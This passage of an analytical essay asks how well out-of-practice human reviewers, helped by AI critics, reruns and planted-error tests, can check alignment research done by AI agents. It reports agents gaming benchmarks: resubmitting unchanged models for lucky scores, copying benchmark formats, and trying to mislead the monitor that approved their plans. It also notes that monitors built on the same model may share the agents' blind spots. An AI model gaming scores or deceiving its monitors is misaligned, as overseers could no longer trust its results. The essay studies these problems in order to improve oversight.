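Anthropic also tried the agents' two best methods on subjects they hadn't been developed for. The best scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. Anyone could read these scores, but explaining them took more knowledge. Wen and colleagues say that the second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on code.

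The failed test in production training was similar. Anthropic's post calls the method its agents' most effective, but the technical report describes it as one of the best, and it had scored 0.78 in the original task, not 0.97. On Claude Sonnet 4 it improved results by half a point, which was within random variation. Wen and colleagues think the underlying idea may be sound. The method needs the untrained model to have clear preferences between two answers, and this model's preferences weren't clear. They suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, by making the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

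If they are right, a better version of the test could succeed. A reviewer who considers only the failure might therefore drop a good method, but she can't accept every excuse either, or she would never drop a bad one. To decide whether to drop the method, she has to know which explanations for the failure are plausible and which experiment would tell them apart. This is normal science, even though the project began as number-go-up research.

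Wen and colleagues also report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions would have. This is evidence from actual alignment research for Leike's claim that judging is easier than producing. But the people judging were practising researchers, and two of them had just spent seven days on the same problem.

Wen and colleagues describe some of the agents' ideas as "alien", meaning that people probably wouldn't have thought of them. In one, the agent checks whether the weak teacher's label for each example fits the way the strong model already groups similar examples, and trains only on the half that fits best. People can still follow this idea, but Wen and colleagues expect ideas that are hard for people to verify if developers reward agents only for results, and Anthropic warns of an "alien science". One remedy they suggest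 is to train agents to make their work understandable, but someone would have to judge whether an explanation is both understandable and true.

### Ten alignment failures and 1,601 methods

The August 2026 experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, was part of a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. The copies proposed training methods, tried them on small models and compared scores on a shared leaderboard.

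The researchers put much of their judgement into the scoring. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A model that improves from 60% to 76% on a test has closed 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 of the gap to 100%. Suppose a method closes 0.4 of the gap on two tests of deception but only 0.05 on a third. The ordinary average is 0.28, but Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, here the cube root of the three numbers' product, which is 0.2. A method that made no progress on one test would score zero overall, so agents couldn't win by neglecting a test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid one benchmark for each fault from the agents.

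The agents' leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the methods they found didn't generalise. A reviewer who no longer does research could have recognised both results, but someone had to think of using several benchmarks and hiding another from the agents.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose fixes, with up to eight hours each. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours. Agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

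The study acknowledges that its comparison favoured the agents. The researchers had one attempt each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. When scores are noisy, the best of many tends to overstate how good the winning method is. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 20% of the gap, but random variation moves each measured score by about 3 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, or 20 + 2.6 × 3 ≈ 28%. A reviewer can deal with this by following a rule that somebody must run the winning method again.

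Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well. In April, though, giving each agent a different starting point had helped a lot, even when the suggestion was vague. The August agents may have needed less direction partly because they had a survey of earlier research to read before they began.

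### Who caught the cheating in August

People caught the cheating in April, but Claude did most of that work in August. Before each training run, one copy of Opus 4.8 read the agent's code and rejected it if it broke the rules, for instance by using test data. Another copy compared the code with the agent's written description of the method. After the runs, another monitor scanned the agents' records, including their reasoning, and Opus 4.8 read every flagged record in full.

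It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In 10 it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans (some cases involved more than one trick). Only one of the 39 entries reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

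The 2.4% includes only cheating that Claude detected. The agents, the monitors and the model that reread the records were all versions of Claude, mostly the same version, so they may miss the same kinds of cheating. None of the categories is as surprising as the label extraction in April, which could mean that the researchers had blocked that method or that the monitors detected only familiar kinds of cheating. To find out which, a reviewer who no longer does research would have to read some of the 1,562 records that Claude cleared.

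In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the version of their study on Anthropic's website, Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that the task is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They contrast this with the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In their paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner say more cautiously that benchmarks people chose in advance decide whether a fix works. This is more accurate, because the people who chose them were fallible too. The paper also names faults that the approach can't address, including some so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them, so the agents have no score to improve.

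### Two projects judged by people who had done the same research

Few alignment problems come with a score, so it is useful to know what happens when agents work without one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data in a table differ from the data a model expects. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

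They rejected both. The personas project scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the other scored 1. The agents had handled all the engineering, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents then abandoned their ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five hours. The authors complained about badly motivated data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that obscured what the agents had done.

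The authors found these faults mainly by reading, but they had spent months on the same question, so this doesn't show that reading is enough. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the project on table data, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work. He also named earlier papers that had already covered most of the agent's contribution. A reviewer with general training can spot the faulty logic, but needs knowledge of the field to recognise that the work isn't new.

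AI reviewers found many of the same faults. The agents could use three outside reviewing tools and a copy of the model that acted as a referee. The referee did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision. Like the human reviewer, it noticed that the personas project had tested hand-picked traits. But it mixed its serious criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They answered fundamental objections by adding caveats. They also put too much weight on the one outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

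A reviewer who had stopped doing research and was given the same list of AI criticisms would have had to decide which ones were fatal. She could have avoided that decision by rejecting both papers for exceeding the conference's nine-page limit, but a paper's length is no reason to distrust its safety result. The AI reviewers might not have helped her tell good work from bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

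The experiment was also limited to two papers, and the human reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed nearly all the same weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues also published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work. Having reviewers who had stopped doing research judge it too would show how much the authors' recent experience had helped.

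The agents' weakest decisions were about data and tests, and other evidence suggests that agents often make these decisions differently from people. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the ideas behind 152 highly rated conference papers and asked for experiment plans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plans matched the human researchers' plans at 0.52 for the aims of the experiments, but only 0.31 for the set-up and 0.36 for the choice of baselines. The agents tended to use standard models and measures whatever the question, and conventional choices like these tend to pass a checklist. The agents' choices may sometimes have been just as good as the researchers', and most of the plans came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

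### Ideas before and after someone carried them out

A reviewer of automated research also has to decide which proposals deserve resources. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts judge research ideas that nobody has tried yet. They took 19 ideas from human researchers and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all about language models and already rated by experts in an earlier study. They then recruited 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out one idea and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

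| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers rated the AI's above the human ones on every measure. Once the ideas had been tried, the AI's scored lower than the human ones on every measure. That later gap could be due to chance when each idea is counted once, but the larger drop in the AI ideas' scores probably isn't. A laboratory that had chosen by the first ratings would have picked mostly AI ideas and got no better results. In most cases, the ratings from before and after the ideas were tried were only weakly related.

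The reviewers' comments help explain why. Those who rated the proposals often assumed the method would work, and some said so. Those who reviewed the finished papers could see the results and noticed missing comparisons, unusual measures and high costs, which the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. Some AI proposals also included studies with native speakers or other experts, but the people carrying out the proposals replaced these with cheaper automatic scoring. Removing the six ideas where this happened didn't change the conclusions.

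The reviewers of the finished papers had written about 14 papers each on average. The team drew them from a similar population to the proposal raters, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the earlier ratings. The proposals didn't contain the information the raters needed. The experiment covered only 43 projects, all on new ways of prompting language models, so the gap could be different for other research.

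Experts also struggle to predict machine-learning results. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 experts tried to predict which of two ideas in language research would perform better. They were right 48.9% of the time, about what chance would give. A system that combined a specially trained GPT-4.1 with a tool for finding relevant papers was right 64.4% of the time. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, including some from an AI agent.

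The benchmark paper calls such prediction a skill that experts acquire only through substantial experience, but its own result gives little support to this, because the experts' experience didn't help them. Having worked on a topic also made no difference in the economists' forecasts that DellaVigna and Pope collected. Practising researchers therefore have no advantage here for reviewers to lose when they stop doing research. Both findings concern predictions from short descriptions, though, and a researcher choosing her own next experiment knows much more than a short description contains.

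*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) later reported cheaper models that predict as well as the strongest general ones in language research, based on results from public leaderboards. It includes too few experiments to show how much such models would help people choose ideas. Leaderboards also show only which method scored higher, not whether the score was worth raising.

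### What a lapsed reviewer could still check

Chen and colleagues' agents trained each method for about half an hour. When experiments are this short, a laboratory can run every proposal and compare the scores, so it matters little if reviewers can't predict which proposals will work. Those predictions matter again when each run takes a lot of time or compute. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder faults may show up only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably.

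None of these works measures what share of alignment research falls into each kind. Leike's comment that most of it isn't crisp suggests that work with a trustworthy score is the smaller part. A reviewer who no longer does research could do most of the checking for that part if others had designed the tests well. How much of the rest they could check depends on the question.

| Question | What a lapsed reviewer would need |
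|---|---|
| Did the score rise on data the agents had never seen? | The scores, and a rule that somebody reruns the winner |
| Did an agent use a known trick? | Complete records and a list of tricks |
| Did an agent use a new trick? | Time to read the method, and a good grasp of the task |
| Does the benchmark measure the fault? | Up-to-date knowledge of how models behave |
| Why did a method fail elsewhere? | Experience with the method, or a colleague who has it |
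| Which fault in a paper is fatal? | Knowledge of the question that the authors had gained over months |
| Which proposal will work? | Results, because even practising experts predict badly |
| Does the evidence show that a model is safe? | Conceptual judgement, which is unreliable even in people who practise it |

The first two questions account for most of the volume. In the August study, agents produced 1,601 methods, and every verdict on them depended on benchmarks that people chose. People picked three to five benchmarks for each of the ten faults, a hidden one for each fault, and three tests of general ability, which makes between 43 and 63 in total if no two faults shared one.

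A mistake in one of these tests would therefore do far more damage than a mistake about one method. Suppose agents tried 150 methods against the test from the invented report on honesty training, which a model could pass by being evasive. The methods that taught the model to be evasive would tend to rank highest on the leaderboard. A reviewer who no longer did research could check every score without finding the problem. She would have to read what the winning model had written and notice that it had stopped answering the questions.

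## What could make up for lost practice?

A reviewer who overlooked those evasive answers might recognise them at once if an AI system showed her a transcript and pointed to where the model changed the subject. A laboratory could also have her repeat some of the agents' research, or pay her to keep doing her own. Each remedy could make up for some lost practice but also relies on part of the skill she has lost.

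### Confirming faults that an AI system finds

Leike hoped that AI critics would find the flaws in a piece of work and leave people to confirm them. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark for locating errors in scientific papers, describes the same division of labour, in which a language model marks passages that may be wrong and the reviewer checks those instead of searching the whole paper.

Confirming a flaw can take far less skill than finding it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that found a subtle flaw in a published proof that a method for releasing information from private data protected people's privacy. The agent built a counterexample with three items, which anyone who understands the definition of privacy can work through by hand. Kulkarni still thinks such agents benefit from expert oversight. Flawed safety experiments will also seldom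 come with such a simple counterexample.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (OpenAI, 2022) reports that people judging a model's answers on ordinary tasks found more flaws when they could also read a model's critiques. They found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and took about as long as without critiques.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Paid contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The critic caught many more of these bugs than other contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors edited the critic's list, they caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer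 false ones. They often deleted the critic's comments and seldom added their own. McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as how a particular software library behaves. A reviewer also needs that knowledge to recognise a false report.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found that starting from an AI's review can narrow what developers look at. They hid 48 problems in small programs and had 29 developers review them, sometimes unaided and sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the problems on average. Developers who started from them reported a median of 50%, the same as developers working unaided, and found hardly anything outside the lines GPT-4 mentioned.

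Some developers received a list that named every hidden problem. They kept nearly every item but saved no time, because they had to check each one against the code. Every item was correct, so accepting the whole list without checking would have worked just as well. We therefore can't tell whether these developers would have caught a false alarm.

Newer AI systems find more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), human reviewers in trials like the medical one described earlier found at most a third of planted errors, and training helped them little. The comparison is only rough because the trials used different papers and errors.

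Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. In the earlier example of five checks on one report, the unreported run was also an omission, and catching it without complete logs took experience. AI may help least where a reviewer who has stopped doing research most needs help, though seven errors are too few to be sure.

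Litvak didn't measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that searched published AI papers for objective mistakes. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it reported. The other 53, about one in six, were false alarms.

Checking a criticism takes time as well as knowledge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*, for correctness, importance and evidence. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The scientists spent 469 hours on the ratings, or about 9.5 minutes per criticism. An AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so checking a whole review would take about 40 minutes. Leike allows three hours for a conference review.

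The 40-minute figure is for scientists who knew the paper's subfield. The AI reviewers' wrong criticisms came mostly from misunderstanding the subfield's methods, losing track of long papers, and exaggerating minor issues. Someone who misunderstood the methods in the same way would take the first kind of criticism for a real flaw.

AI reviews may also have little influence on people's verdicts. AAAI, a large AI conference, gave every paper that went to full review in 2026 an AI review without a score. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of respondents to a survey afterwards found the reviews useful, and 49.4% thought they missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

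### Does the helper miss what the author missed?

If an agent wrote the research and a similar model checks it, the two may overlook the same flaws. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers raised similar criticisms 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. This doesn't prove that the AI reviewers miss the same things, because two reviewers who both find a real flaw will also raise similar criticisms. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a more direct result, in which nine AI judges made the same errors so often that together they were worth about two independent votes.

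*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI systems shouldn't write reviews, partly because their reviews are too similar. In the paper's simulation, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. They also reused stock questions, such as how sensitive a method is to its settings, whatever the paper was about.

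Their other reason is that authors can easily raise the scores. In their test, a language model rewrote papers using the papers' AI reviews. The rewritten papers contained no new science but scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers. If a laboratory trained its agents on an AI reviewer's scores, the agents could also learn to raise their scores without improving the science.

Litvak's results are more encouraging, because the systems didn't all miss the same errors. Together they caught 93, while the best one caught 71. A laboratory could therefore use systems from several companies, but the reviewer would have to sort through all of their false alarms.

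Spotting some flaws takes knowledge that isn't in the work itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes very small tests, with five planted bugs in each. Claude caught all the textbook bugs. Other bugs, such as an insurance premium calculated with a fixed 365-day year, were wrong only by a convention of the field. Detection of these ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the field and the family of AI model. A reviewer who knew the convention could have added it to the instructions, but only if she realised that it mattered.

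Authors can also use the helper before a reviewer sees the work. In a pilot of AI feedback at a theoretical computer science conference and a machine learning one, 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix, according to *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026). This is a good use of AI, but it makes the helper less useful to the reviewer, because if agents have already fixed everything the helper can find, the remaining flaws are the ones it misses.

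The earlier invented figures show how much this matters. The reviewer who has stopped doing research finds 40% of flaws by herself. Suppose a helper flags 70% of the flaws, and she correctly confirms nine in ten of those. If she searches for the rest as carefully as before, she finds

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%.

If she checks only the helper's list, she finds 63% of the flaws. The table also covers a helper that shares many of the agents' blind spots and flags only 30% of the flaws. As before, 30 of every 100 papers have one serious flaw, and she wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones.

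| Invented figures | Flaws she finds | Flawed share of approved papers |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 40% | 22% |
| Helper flags 70%, and she keeps searching | 75% | 11% |
| Helper flags 70%, and she checks only its list | 63% | 15% |
| Helper flags 30%, and she keeps searching | 55% | 18% |
| Helper flags 30%, and she checks only its list | 27% | 26% |

A good helper more than makes up for the reviewer's lost practice if she keeps searching for flaws herself, since she found only 70% of them when she was doing research. A poor helper leaves her worse off than having none if she relies on it. She can't easily tell which kind she has, because both produce a list of plausible criticisms.

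### Redoing a sample of the research

A reviewer can repeat a study instead of judging it from the report alone. She can rerun the agents' code to see whether it produces the reported numbers, change the random seed to see whether the result was luck, or rebuild the study from its description. In the invented report on honesty training, a rerun would have reproduced the misleading improvement, because the training examples and test questions would still have shared story templates. If the reviewer had written her own test questions, the improvement would probably have shrunk.

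Attempts to reproduce research often fail for mundane reasons. A paper may have left something out, even if its result was right. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 attempt to reproduce 204 *Science* papers, using material requested from their authors, which succeeded for only 26%. It also cites one researcher's attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers from their text alone, which succeeded for 63.5%. Agents can save all their code and logs, so reruns of their work should fail less often.

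Rebuilding still takes skill, because the reviewer has to decide whether a failure is the paper's fault or her own. Suppose 30% of papers are flawed and a rebuild of a flawed paper fails 90% of the time. If a practising reviewer also fails on 10% of sound papers through her own mistakes, the chance that a failed rebuild means a flawed paper is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 79%.

If a reviewer who is out of practice fails to confirm 40% of sound papers, only about half of the papers she fails to confirm would be flawed, so she would have to investigate every failure before rejecting anything. But investigating failures would give her the kind of practice she has been missing.

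The bigger obstacle is the amount of work to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. By April 2026 the company's developers were submitting 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, while an AI system reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

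People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though they warn that this measure misses many defects.

AI review may not relieve the pressure either. *Level Up!* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and some developers may have turned to AI because they were already struggling.

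Similar growth in research would leave a reviewer little time to repeat studies. The invented reviewer spent 1,000 hours a year reading 100 papers while she was doing research. If papers roughly tripled and reviewers grew by about half, as at He and colleagues' company, she would have about 207 papers to read. At 10 hours each, reading them would take more than a 2,000-hour working year.

Suppose a rebuild takes her 100 hours, half the time she would need to write such a paper. The rebuild would cost $15,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner assumed for a researcher, not much less than the $18,000 Anthropic spent on the whole experiment with its nine agents. An agent could do the work for about $4 an hour, but then she would again be relying on an AI system's judgement.

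Rebuilding a small random sample of approved papers can still show whether a laboratory approves a lot of bad work. If 22% of approved papers are flawed and rebuilding always exposes the flaw, ten rebuilds have a 92% chance of finding at least one flawed paper (1 − 0.78¹⁰). If 5% are flawed, the chance is 40%. Ten rebuilds can give an early warning, but they don't catch flawed papers outside the sample.

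Redoing work makes more sense for the tests that many results depend on. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, 1,601 methods were judged on at most 63 benchmarks. If each took 100 hours to rebuild, one person would need 80 years to rebuild every method but only about three to rebuild every benchmark. A laboratory could manage that, though the people doing it would need to know how current models behave.

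### Keeping reviewers in practice

Reviewing AI-written work may itself be a poor form of practice. In Newman and colleagues' survey, half the developers who compared their experience before and after AI agreed that code review had become less useful for learning new approaches, and 28% disagreed. In their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues warn that AI reviews risk automating "the very skills scientists will need most". Their experiments measure how similar AI reviews are and how easily authors can manipulate them, not whether anyone loses skill.

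Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations have overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Aviation has a precedent in the US Federal Aviation Administration, which in 2013 encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow. But Casner and colleagues' results suggest that practice at the controls may not be enough, because pilots had mainly lost the ability to keep track of the flight in their heads.

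This suggests that researchers should spend more of the reserved time designing experiments and explaining unexpected results than writing code by hand. Working entirely without AI could preserve the wrong skills, because reviewers would learn little about the mistakes agents make. Some of the time would be better spent finding out why agents' experiments failed.

When papers are waiting for review, time reserved for practice means fewer get reviewed. One day a week would take 400 hours a year from the hypothetical reviewer, enough to review 40 papers. Organisations may also cut this time when their automated checkers improve, as in Gan and Gan's model. How much practice would be enough is unknown. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists the effect of AI-written code on reviewers' calibration and skill as a question for future studies.

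A measure that takes less effort is to make reviewers reach a verdict before they see the AI's. Tufano and colleagues suggested this after their experiment. The Alignment journal, a planned research journal for the field, expects to give reviewers an AI report on a paper only after they have filed their own, so that they don't anchor on it. The journal's organisers accept that this may waste time if the AI report raises problems the reviewers would have wanted to discuss. They also plan to use AI before review to flag errors that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two of the paper.

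The organisers are also considering private AI feedback on reviewers' draft reports. The ICLR conference tried this in 2025 on more than 20,000 reviews. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who compared the versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. Reviewers still do the first reading themselves, which keeps them in practice at reviewing but gives them no experience of running experiments.

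### Testing reviewers with planted errors

None of these measures shows a laboratory whether its reviewers' judgement is holding up, but planting errors in the work they review could. Airport security software adds fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for people who oversee AI agents. If someone misses a planted error, their employer could give them a break, different work or more training.

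Such tests would also give reviewers feedback they usually lack, because somebody knows the right answer and can tell them what they missed. They could show reviewers how far to trust their own confidence. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers worked with an AI agent on six tasks, some with an obvious defect and some with a hidden one. The experiment recorded how thorough the programmers thought they had been and, separately, whether they fixed the defect. A laboratory could make the same comparison for its reviewers.

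Measuring one reviewer's detection rate takes many planted errors. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 40%, a laboratory would need about 40 errors in each of two tests. With one error per paper and 10 hours per review, each test would take 400 hours. Detecting a fall from 70% to 60% would take about 350 errors per test, which is more papers than one reviewer could read in a year. The laboratory could put several errors in each paper, as Litvak did, but a paper with ten errors looks suspicious. It could also pool the results of many reviewers, which would show whether the group was getting worse but not which reviewers were.

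Tests can also do harm. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the results to judge staff, and that people may start working towards the measure. Reviewers who expect planted errors may look for those and pay less attention to everything else. Somebody also has to remove each planted error before anyone relies on the paper.

Someone also has to invent the errors for these tests. McAleese and colleagues had contractors check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The AAAI researchers used a language model to plant errors in 120 accepted papers, which would make tests easy to produce. But a model can plant only the kinds of mistake it has learned. To keep the test up to date, a laboratory would need people who still run experiments and record what went wrong.
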